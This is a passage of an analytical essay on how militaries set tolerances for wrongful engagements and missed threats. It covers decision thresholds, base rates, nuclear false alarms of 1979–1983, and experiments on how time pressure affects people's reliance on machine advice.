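Here C_hold is the cost of correctly leaving a harmless contact alone, and C_hit is the cost of correctly engaging an attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrongful engagement costs 1 and a miss costs 9, but the ship is running out of interceptors and firing one adds a cost of 2. A wrongful engagement now costs 3 and a correct one costs 2, so the threshold rises from 10% to 3 / (3 + 7), or 30%. A crew that is short of interceptors should therefore require stronger evidence of an attack before firing.

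In the heartbeat example, the expected harm from a miss depends on how likely an untreated patient is to have a stroke. With the same detector, raising the assumed probability of a stroke from 2.5% to 3.7% and then 5.5% lowers the best threshold for acting on the alarm from 38% to 29% and then 22%.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer an organisation's unstated accepted error rate from its decisions to fire. A crew that fires at contacts it thinks are 5% likely to be hostile is acting as if a miss were at least 19 times worse than a wrongful engagement.

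The best threshold is often not the most accurate one. In *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, Lynn and Barrett (2014) simulated a person judging whether faces were angry, where a false alarm lost 15 points and a miss lost 1. The most accurate threshold gave 84% correct answers and an expected score of 7.1 points, while a more cautious one gave 82% and 7.5 points. Likewise, if an air-defence unit's accuracy falls slightly after a change in its procedures, the unit may be performing better or much worse, and the accuracy figure alone can't show which.

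The rule is hard to apply because no one can measure how many lost airliners would be as bad as one lost destroyer. The people who choose this ratio are usually on the side that the weapon protects, so they may give the passengers too little weight without noticing. Supporters of the rule can answer that every decision to fire implies some ratio, and that other people can dispute it only once someone has written it down. That seems right, but a written ratio can also make a guess look more precise than it is.

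### A share of what?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system tracks 1,000 contacts and engages 95% of the hostile ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Its error rate depends on how many of the contacts are hostile and on which total the errors are divided by.

| | 10 hostile contacts | 200 hostile contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile contacts engaged | 9.5 | 190 |
| Harmless contacts engaged | 49.5 | 40 |
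| Wrong decisions, as a share of all contacts | 5% | 5% |
| Wrongful engagements, as a share of harmless contacts | 5% | 5% |
| Wrongful engagements, as a share of all engagements | 84% | 17% |

The same system, with the same settings, is wrong in about one engagement in six during a heavy raid and about five in six on a quiet day. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a 5% error rate in both cases, but people under the flight path might care more about the share of engagements that are wrong.

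If a system with these hypothetical rates had classified the nine missiles and 41,000 coalition flights of the 2003 Iraq war, it would have attacked about 240 friendly flights for every missile it engaged. Patriot's real false-alarm rate was far lower than 5%, and it had to be because friendly flights so greatly outnumbered missiles.

Whether a "hostile" label justifies firing also depends on the base rate, the share of all contacts that are hostile. If 10 contacts in 1,000 are hostile, a contact labelled hostile has a 16% chance of being so. If a miss is nine times worse than wrongly firing, the threshold is 10%, and firing is justified under the rule even though 84% of the engagements will be wrong. If a miss is only four times worse, the threshold is 20%, and the crew should hold fire until it has better evidence than the label. At the ratio of missiles to flights in Iraq, the label alone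 would justify firing only if a miss were about 240 times worse.

Kaivanto and Steel (2019), who ask how sure scientists should be before they accept a claim, conclude from the same theory that nobody can set such a threshold sensibly without base-rate information. This is a problem for a crew because the base rate can change within minutes when a raid begins. A crew that believes it is under heavy attack may treat a labelled contact as 83% likely to be hostile when the true figure is 16%. When time is short, it may have to fire before it can find out whether that belief is correct.

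An overall target can also hide failure on rare cases. Singh and colleagues tested methods that guarantee, for example, that 90% of the time the correct answer will be among those a machine offers. On data in which one class was rare, a method could meet such a target while including the correct answer for 96% of cases in the common class and less than 1% in the rare one. Setting a separate target for each class raised the rate for the rare class by 62 percentage points on average. None of their 15 datasets was military, but the same problem applies to air defence. The rare class is the missile in peacetime but may be the airliner in a mass raid, where a system that was right about 99% of contacts could still be wrong about every airliner.

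### Losing the option to wait

Besides firing or holding fire, the crew often has a third choice, which is to keep watching. Suppose a contact is 30% likely to be hostile, and a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful engagement. The crew could wait for a check that will settle whether the contact is hostile, such as a visual identification by a fighter pilot. If it is hostile, there is a 5% risk that the crew will lose its last chance to fire while waiting.

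| Choice | Cost if hostile (30% likely) | Cost if harmless (70% likely) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire now | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Hold fire | 4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Wait for the check | 4, but only 5% of the time | 0 | 0.06 |

Waiting is by far the best choice, and a crew that waits will never attack a harmless contact. If the contact appears too late for any check, firing becomes the best remaining choice, because 0.7 is less than 1.2, and the chance of a wrongful engagement rises from zero to 70%. The chance rises because the crew can no longer check first, even though it is as careful as before and values the lives of the people on board just as much.

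Waiting can be better than firing at once, even when it is quite dangerous. The expected loss from waiting here is 1.2 times the risk of missing the last chance to fire, so waiting remains the better choice until that risk reaches 58%. A crew that fires early because waiting "might be too late" should therefore probably have some idea how likely that is.

The extra errors can also be missed threats. If the same contact were only 10% likely to be hostile, the expected loss would be 0.9 from firing and 0.4 from holding fire, so a crew that could not wait should hold fire and accept a 10% chance of a missed threat. Losing the option to wait increases wrongful engagements when the threshold favours firing, and missed threats when it favours holding fire. In air defence, where a missed threat may sink the ship, the increase is often in wrongful engagements.

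Real checks are rarely decisive. Suppose the check is right 90% of the time for both hostile and harmless contacts. With the same 5% risk, the expected loss from waiting is about 0.24, still much lower than from firing at once. But if the check is right only 60% of the time, it is useless, because the probability of hostility would still be 22% after a result of "harmless". That is above the 20% threshold, so the crew would fire anyway.

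Singh and colleagues derive a general break-even point for sending doubtful cases to a human expert. Review is worthwhile if the cost per case is less than the total saving from avoided errors divided by the number of cases reviewed. They treat the cost of a review as a fixed sum and allow for experts who make mistakes. For a crew under missile attack, a review takes time, and each second matters more as the missile gets closer, so a check worth making with 40 seconds left may not be worth making with 10.

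In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu studied an observer that receives a stream of weak clues and must choose between two explanations before a deadline, whose exact timing it may not know. The observer should keep watching while the probability it assigns to one of the explanations lies between a lower and an upper bound. They proved that under the best policy these bounds move closer together over time and eventually meet. The observer therefore demands strong evidence at first and less later. At the last moment it should choose using whatever evidence it has, even if that evidence barely favours one side. Lowering the standard of proof as time runs out can therefore be the correct policy.

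The proof requires the penalty for missing the deadline to be at least half the penalty for a wrong answer. If it is smaller, the observer may do better to let the deadline pass, an exception that matters a great deal for nuclear warning.

A decision may also have no deadline, only a penalty for delay. Liang (2026), in *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models*, proved that when the penalty for each moment of waiting is higher, the observer should keep watching over a narrower range of beliefs and stop sooner. Where the best policy uses a single alarm threshold, a higher penalty lowers that threshold.

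Frazier and Yu's deadline resembles an imposed window, while Liang's penalty for delay resembles one that somebody chooses. An order to finish a target list by nightfall raises that penalty, so an officer who takes the order seriously will settle for weaker evidence. The officer's decision is rational in both models, but in the second a commander could prevent the added error by changing the order.

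Less time also makes the evidence less clear, which can increase wrongful engagements even if the threshold stays the same. Lynn and Barrett point out that the best bias depends on how well the observer can tell the alternatives apart. The harder that is, the more the observer should favour the less harmful mistake.

In an invented example, half the contacts are hostile missiles and half are harmless aircraft. Software gives each contact a score, and the scores of the two groups form overlapping bell curves of equal width. A miss is nine times worse than a wrongful engagement, so the crew fires at any contact at least 10% likely to be hostile. After a minute of tracking, the centres of the curves are three standard deviations apart, and the crew fires at 22% of the aircraft and misses 1.3% of the missiles. After 15 seconds, the centres are only 1.5 standard deviations apart. With the same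 10% threshold, the crew still misses 1.3% of the missiles but fires at 76% of the aircraft.

So almost all the harm from the lost 45 seconds falls on the people in the harmless aircraft, even though the commander's standard of proof has not changed.

### How militaries set tolerances

Most militaries set error tolerances indirectly, by several means that limit different things. Few write down how much worse one kind of error is than another and calculate a threshold from that.

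Rules of engagement are orders about when a unit may fire. They usually require evidence, such as a hostile act, or someone's permission, and seldom include a probability. The legal standard for cases of doubt isn't a percentage either. If a threat arrives before the unit gets an answer, requiring permission works like setting a very high threshold for firing. The US Air Force's 2003 order to Patriot units had this effect, and nobody had to state how many missed missiles were acceptable.

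Software with a confidence threshold recommends or engages a target when its score passes a set value, which a commander can raise or lower. The threshold is less exact than it looks, because a score of 90 is not a 90% probability unless someone has checked it against real outcomes. Singh and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds fail to control errors when a model is overconfident. How people act on a known error rate can also reveal more about the error they accept than the threshold does. According to Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026), Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system called Lavender despite evidence that as many as 10% of its identifications were wrong.

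A civilian-casualty limit is the maximum number of bystanders that planners may expect a strike to kill, or the number above which a more senior officer must approve the strike. It differs from an error rate, which is the share of all strikes that hit the wrong target. Planners estimate bystander deaths on the assumption that the target is the right one. If the intelligence is wrong and the house belongs to a teacher, they can respect the limit and still carry out a wrongful engagement. A force could stay under its limit on every strike even if a fifth of its targets were mistakes.

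When time is short, permission may be impossible to obtain, software has less data to score, and people have less time to watch a building to see who is inside. Errors may therefore increase even if the written limits stay the same.

Policy can also set a general attitude to risk. In a memorandum of 9 January, the US Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, told its leaders to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define alignment, which usually means how well an AI system does what people intend. The sentence comes from a passage about a race to adopt military AI, and the same passage requires metrics for how fast the department deploys it. The memorandum sets no error rate for attacks or threshold for firing, and the sentence is not evidence that commanders may accept more wrongful engagements.

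The memorandum could still affect errors indirectly. It lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It also calls for the latest AI models to be in use within 30 days of public release. A commander who relies on a model's scores needs to know how often they are right, and a new model may need new measurements. If the department replaces models faster than it can test them, it will know less about the probabilities the threshold depends on.

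In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung argue that the department now measures success by the speed of adoption instead of reliability. This slightly overstates the case, since the memorandum also asks for measures of "mission impact". But they are right that the memorandum gives no detailed guidance on complying with the laws of armed conflict.

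### Nuclear warning

The tolerance for launching nuclear weapons on a false alarm has stayed very low, even though a president has only minutes to decide. A short window therefore does not always raise the accepted risk of a wrongful attack.

The threshold rule can explain this if the harm from each error is counted correctly. A launch cannot stop warheads that are already in flight, so the harm from a miss is only what the country loses by waiting until they land. That is chiefly its land-based missiles, since those on submarines might survive. A wrongful launch starts a nuclear war. If that is 99 times worse, to invent a number, the threshold is 99%. A president who is less than 99% sure that the attack is real when time runs out should let the deadline pass, as in the exception to Frazier and Yu's result.

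The United States came closest to testing this in 1979 and 1980. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, displayed a mass Soviet missile attack. Software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live warning display. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, but the president was not on board. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation six minutes later, when satellite data did not confirm any missiles.

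The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records, quotes former CIA director Robert Gates's account of how the alarm reached the White House. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that 250 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, and he chose to wait for confirmation before calling Carter. The aide called back and said there were 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, the aide called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

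The date of the call is uncertain. The Archive places it in November 1979, and Gates's mention of exercise tapes fits the false alarm of that month. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, when another false alarm began at 2:26 in the morning, which better fits the hour of the call.

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced the June alarm to a faulty chip in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to other command posts. Those messages normally reported zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. Officers became suspicious within minutes because no sensor had detected a launch, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts.

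The senators also counted how often the warning system had raised lesser alarms. From January 1979 to June 1980:

- Officers held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual readings or changes to the sensors.
- They held 147 to evaluate a possible threat to North America.
- Four went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders.
- None reached the final stage, a missile attack conference, which brings in the president.

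All 147 possible threats were false alarms, so the accepted error rate at that stage was 100% of alarms. This was deliberate because, as Hart and Goldwater explain, the sensors had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch. The accepted error rate then fell at each step as the possible consequences became worse.

The same logic allows a lower threshold for steps that commanders can reverse than for those they can't. During the June alarm, bomber crews started their engines and then shut them down again. The wasted effort was trivial compared with losing the bombers on the ground, so the threshold for starting the engines could be close to zero. A 1980 Defense Department memo in the National Security Archive said that bombers must go on higher alert at any missile warning, however unlikely it might later look. Officials demanded much stronger evidence before launching missiles, which nobody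 can call back after launch. A government study from around 1960, described by the National Security Archive (2019), called it "essential" not to launch them because of a false warning.

Designers also tried to improve the evidence. The American system uses satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor and radar to track the missile. A fault that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor is unlikely to affect the other, so agreement between them is much stronger evidence than two readings from the same source. After June 1980, the officer who puts the bombers on alert received orders that, under most conditions, NORAD's messages should be compared with data direct from the sensors.

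A reversible step may still do harm. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their screens and order one in response. A US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites, which PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes as newly in service, reported an American missile launch. Keating recounts how the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false and decided not to alert his superiors. If he had been wrong, his leaders would have lost some of the few minutes they had to respond. He accepted the risk of missing a real attack to avoid contributing to a wrongful launch.

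Tolerance for false alarms was low partly because individuals showed good sense and partly because governments spent money to give leaders more time to decide. In 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, reportedly told a general that the country would never launch on warning while he held office, even if that meant building 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive an attack. That would have been a very expensive way to keep the option to wait. A critique from within the Carter administration similarly argued that policy should not force a president to decide in a few minutes, even if a president might be able to.

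Yet the tolerance is not zero. In the late 1970s the United States added to its war plans an option to launch while under attack. William Odom, a White House aide, argued in 1979 that the country should cancel the option because the sensors were not good enough and the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. His superiors disregarded the advice. President Reagan directed that the country should not rely irrevocably on such a launch, but should leave Soviet planners uncertain whether it would happen. Supporters thought this uncertainty would deter an attack, a benefit that the simple threshold rule leaves out, but the policy also carries some risk of launching by mistake.

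The size of that risk is hard to judge from alarms that ended well. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated the false data. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials might have reacted more dangerously if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. A crisis raises the probability that people assign to an attack before they look at the screen, so the same false warning brings them closer to the threshold for firing.

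## What does time pressure do to people who receive a machine's advice?

Many military systems recommend a decision but leave the final choice to a person, who can err in two ways. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine gave no warning. A Patriot operator who approves an attack on a friendly jet because the software has labelled it a missile may be showing this bias. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although, according to the paper, the ship's Aegis system had identified it correctly.

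Several experiments have found that people rely more on a machine's advice under time pressure. It is less clear that they also accept more of its mistakes, although time pressure might be expected to worsen automation bias because accepting advice is quicker than checking it.

### Planning missile strikes against the clock

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues gave participants a simplified version of Tomahawk cruise missile planning. Participants had to match missiles on several ships to a list of missions, with too few missiles for all of them. They had to follow absolute rules, such as which warhead a mission needed, and try to meet preferences, such as serving high-priority missions first. They could match the missiles by hand or use an automatic tool, whose plans always obeyed the absolute rules but were usually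 not the best possible.

The analysis covered 16 people, mostly MIT students. In the relaxed version, they had five minutes. In the hurried version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of using the tool were about twice as high in the hurried version, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 3.42. Doubling the odds less than doubles the probability. If half the people used the tool in the relaxed version, about two-thirds would use it in the hurried one.

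Participants' scores were not measurably worse in the hurried version. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the time pressure may have been too mild to affect them, or that the tool made up for the lost time. With only 16 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate drop in scores. The hurried version also added work, because participants had to plan twice in the same five minutes, so some of the extra calls may have come from the second plan.

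In interviews afterwards, several participants said they should have used the tool when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think straight. Time pressure can therefore also stop people from using help they need. Other participants had refused to use the tool because they didn't know the algorithm and thought they could do better by hand, and they seemed to suffer most from the change of orders. The best score in the hurried version went to someone who accepted the tool's plan as good enough and then improved it by reassigning two missiles.

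The tool in that experiment never broke an absolute rule. An earlier paper by Mary Cummings, one of the researchers, tested advice that could be plainly wrong (*Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, 2004). Her participants redirected missiles already in flight. Ranked recommendations from a computer sped up their decisions but led to more errors when the ranking was wrong.

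### When the machine is wrong or gives no warning

Automation bias can occur without a tight deadline. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without one. When the aid made a wrong recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time. The students were not trained pilots, and the experiment did not vary the time available.

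*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes similar experiments with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An aid diagnosed faults, and participants could open other readings to check its diagnoses. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, between 21% and 75% of participants followed it, depending on the study. Most of those who followed it had not checked it properly. Only a minority of people who had looked at all the necessary readings made the same mistake.

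If people go wrong mainly because they skip checking the machine's advice, having less time should lead to more errors, because checking takes time. But in their experiments, Manzey and colleagues also found people who saw the contradictory readings and discounted them, and others who opened the readings without taking them in. More time would not necessarily have helped either group.

Two studies compared the effects of wrong advice with those of no advice. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a simulated military command task. One aid only organised the information, and three others recommended decisions in varying detail. All four aids improved decisions when they were right. When they were wrong, people decided less accurately than with no aid, and the loss was largest when the aid recommended a single best decision. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found the same pattern in pilots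 dealing with ice on an aircraft's wings or tail. When the aid was wrong, the pilots did worse mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

Whether an aid is worth having depends on how often it is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unhurried operator is right 80% of the time alone, 95% with correct advice and 45% with wrong advice. The aid helps if it is right more than 70% of the time, because 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 45 = 80. Now suppose that hurry lowers those figures to 65%, 90% and 30%. The aid then helps if it is right more than about 58% of the time. Wrong advice still lowers the operator's accuracy by 35 percentage points, but correct advice now raises it by 25 points instead of 15. A military could sensibly give a hurried crew a less accurate aid than it would give unhurried planners, but it would have to expect more wrong decisions.

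### Experiments that changed the time available

The clearest test of time pressure comes from face matching, the task a border officer does when comparing a traveller with a passport photograph. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 129 American adults each saw 78 pairs of faces, for 2, 5 or 10 seconds a pair. After each pair disappeared, participants answered "same" or "different", saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and gave a final answer. The researchers had told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

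| Viewing time | Final answers that were correct | Trials on which people changed their answer | Relative fall in accuracy after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31% |

People changed their answers more often when they had seen the faces for less time, and the aid improved their accuracy more. Worse first answers can explain part of this. People were less accurate on their own after only 2 seconds, so an accurate aid disagreed with them more often and gave them more chances to change. More switching doesn't by itself show that hurried people trusted the aid more.

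In the last column, hurried people accepted more of the aid's mistakes, but the difference was not statistically significant. The aid made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a modest effect. An earlier version with an easier set of faces showed the same general pattern, but none of the effects was significant.

The aid alone would have been wrong on 7.7% of the pairs, but when a person made the final decision, about 21% of the answers were wrong. At every viewing time, people failed to correct many of the aid's mistakes and also overruled it when it was right. If human approval of a weapon's decisions followed this pattern, it would leave many of the machine's errors in place and add new ones. However, the participants couldn't look at the faces again after seeing the advice, and a person who could check the advice independently might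 do better.

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels play drone operators and decide whether to attack a group of enemies. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds to decide, with or without a recommendation from an AI system. They attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60% of those where it would kill enemies but might also harm civilians or infrastructure.

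Salatino and colleagues report an effect on how often people attacked only for the type of scenario. Time pressure did affect how responsible participants felt. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rating was 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with 4. It was 75 without AI advice and 69 with it. The researchers see the effect of time as support for the idea that hurried people rely too much on machines. That goes further than their data, because people can feel slightly less responsible and still make the same decisions, and the researchers don't report how often participants followed wrong advice. With 36 participants, the experiment also can't rule out a small change in how often people attacked.

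Time pressure appears to make people worse at catching a machine's mistakes. Tatasciore and Loft studied this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* Their participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. Salatino and colleagues report that participants with 12 seconds to decide detected fewer of the automation's errors than those with 25.

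Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this once alone and again at least two weeks later with AI estimates. Half the images in each round had a time limit. AI advice improved the estimates overall and reduced the effect of the time limit. But about 7% of the time, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after bad advice. These changes were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

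Because the answers were percentages, the researchers could examine how far people moved towards the advice. A common measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward the advice on average. In their own statistical model, the AI estimate had almost as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's first estimate did, and the AI's influence was greater under time pressure.

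A small change in the weight an officer gives to a machine's advice can determine whether the officer fires. In an invented example, an officer thinks a radar contact is 10% likely to be hostile, the software's estimate is 60%, and the threshold for firing is 30%. An officer who gives the advice a weight of 0.3 ends up at 25% and holds fire, while one who gives it a weight of 0.5 ends up at 35% and fires.

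Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image of luggage. Hurried people did not do better by deferring to a good aid in either of the two experiments, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. The aid could reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if its advice came after the person's own assessment.

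Other researchers cite this study for different conclusions. Salatino and colleagues stress that participants agreed with many wrong recommendations, while Rosbach and colleagues list it as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. Both could be true, since people might reject more advice overall and still accept many wrong recommendations.

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high. Time pressure raised the miss rate by 9.4 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 4.0. The aid didn't help here either, as people were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it. If the same held for an air-defence crew, time pressure would mainly add missed threats. But a crew that fears a missile far more than a wrongful engagement may use a different threshold for identifying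 threats than a person screening luggage in a laboratory.

Studies fairly often, but not always, find that people rely more on a machine's advice under time pressure. The evidence that time pressure leads people with such advice to make more errors is weaker. Hurried people make worse decisions on their own, and there is some evidence that they catch fewer of a machine's mistakes or make larger errors when they follow its advice. But a good aid can offset much of the harm from time pressure.

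### Advice about whether to kill

Of these studies, the one that found the strongest deference set no time limit for the decision. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to imagine flying an armed drone and showed them pictures of children and other civilians who might die if they made a mistake. Eight aerial photographs then flashed for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

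In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a life-sized robot or a projection of it. They changed their identifications in 58% of cases where the robot disagreed. The students' initial answers were right 72% of the time, but only 54% of their final answers were right when the robot had disagreed. In an online version with 423 adults, people changed their answers in 67% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Neither the robot's physical presence nor its human appearance made much difference.

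Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They couldn't see the symbols again, didn't learn whether earlier answers had been right, and felt unsure of their own memory. In the online experiment they rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and given that belief, it was reasonable to change an uncertain answer. But they mistakenly credited the robot with an ability it didn't have, even though it had introduced itself as fallible.

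People were also less likely to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies, so they were harder to persuade to attack than to hold back. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that real operators may also be less susceptible to bad advice to harm people than to bad advice to hold back. They acknowledge that their task bore no resemblance to real military identification, and they recommend repeating the work with trained personnel.

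Those experiments also had no human adviser, so they can't show whether people defer to machines in particular. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared robot and human advisers. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked through command exercises with either a robot or a human assistant. They then faced a written dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. After advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 cadets changed again.

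The similarity suggests that some of what researchers call automation bias is a general willingness to take advice. Some cadets may also have changed their answers simply because they considered the dilemma a second time. No group repeated it without advice, so this possibility can't be ruled out. The comparison did not involve time pressure.

### Cadets and the public

In the largest military comparison, Kahn and colleagues gave an online identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 had attended university and were 25 or younger.

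Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they faced ten more, five easier and five harder, with time limits of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

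| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the summary statistics | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer, according to the comparison of experimental conditions | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
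| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The table has two rows for switching because the paper gives two different rates. Cadets changed their answers less often than the public on both measures. On the second, cadets switched 8.5% of the time when they believed the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when they believed it was still in testing. The public's rate barely differed between the two. Neither group responded very differently to an AI algorithm than to a human analyst.

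Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 such rounds, and the public in 143 of 1,592. These totals include rounds in which the advice was right, so the percentages understate how often participants followed wrong advice when they received it. The fourth row corrects for this, using a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. By either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice.

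The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. But the AI's advice was right in only about half the rounds, so if 44% of all rounds count as rejections of correct advice, people rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. That figure probably includes many rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The cadets had been right in 77% of the practice rounds, so this could account for most of their supposed rejections. The study offers little basis for saying how common algorithm aversion is in either group.

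The study also can't isolate the effect of time pressure. The time limits varied along with other conditions, including how much of the aircraft was hidden, and the researchers don't compare 10 seconds with 7 at the same level of difficulty. The study measured how two groups treat advice in a hurried task, so it can't show how the same people would have treated it with more time.

### Training and display design

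Kahn and colleagues think that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets differed from the public in other ways too. They were all at one American academy, 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public, and they took the test three years later. They were also much better at the task. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have more reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but the model can't adjust for everything that distinguishes a cadet from other students.

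The life-support experiments give more direct evidence about training. People who had never seen the aid fail during training were less likely to check its diagnoses properly. Manzey and colleagues also found that a failure affected people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. These findings favour letting crews see the machine make mistakes before they depend on it, although a crew that has seen a memorable failure could become too reluctant to accept good advice.

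People rarely get this kind of experience with a very reliable machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving the machine may therefore reduce its mistakes but make people less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Professional experience seems to give people some protection against a machine's wrong advice, but not complete protection. The pathologists with more experience and more confidence in their unaided judgements relied less on the AI. But relying less helps only when the AI is wrong, and in that experiment its advice improved the estimates overall.

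The evidence is mixed on whether a recommendation does more harm when wrong than a display that only provides information. The targeting and icing experiments suggest that it does. But when Manzey and colleagues tested three aids on engineering students, automation bias appeared whether the aid only diagnosed the fault, also listed the necessary actions, or carried them out once the student agreed.

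In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, participants spent more time checking the diagnosis when the system would act by itself unless they vetoed it than when they had to carry out its recommendations. This suggests that human veto doesn't make people more passive, as one might expect it to. Manzey and colleagues caution that the veto came with a fixed time limit and that practice also affected the results, so the type of control may not explain the difference.

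Having people make their own assessment before they see the machine's advice may help more. In the luggage experiments, the aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when people worked in this order. However, making that assessment takes up part of a short decision window with a judgement the machine has already made. It is also not a complete remedy, since participants in the face-matching study also answered first and still did worse than the aid alone.

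### From volunteers to combat crews

Hardly any of these participants did the task for a living. Most were students, cadets or paid volunteers who had learned it minutes earlier, whereas an air-defence operator may have trained for months on one system. Training could make operators better at spotting a false label, or it could teach them to trust the system. The results from pilots and pathologists make it unlikely that professional skill removes automation bias altogether, but they don't show how large the bias would be in a missile crew.

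The drone and aircraft experiments also differed from real use because their advice was no better than chance and enemies were common. A deployed system should be right much more often, and most of what it tracks may be harmless. A crew may grow complacent after watching a screen for weeks before the first real alarm, which a cadet who sees ten aircraft in a few minutes has no time to do. In that respect, the survey could understate the danger. It also measured only what people did with advice they received, so it can't show how many attackers a crew would miss if the system gave no warning.

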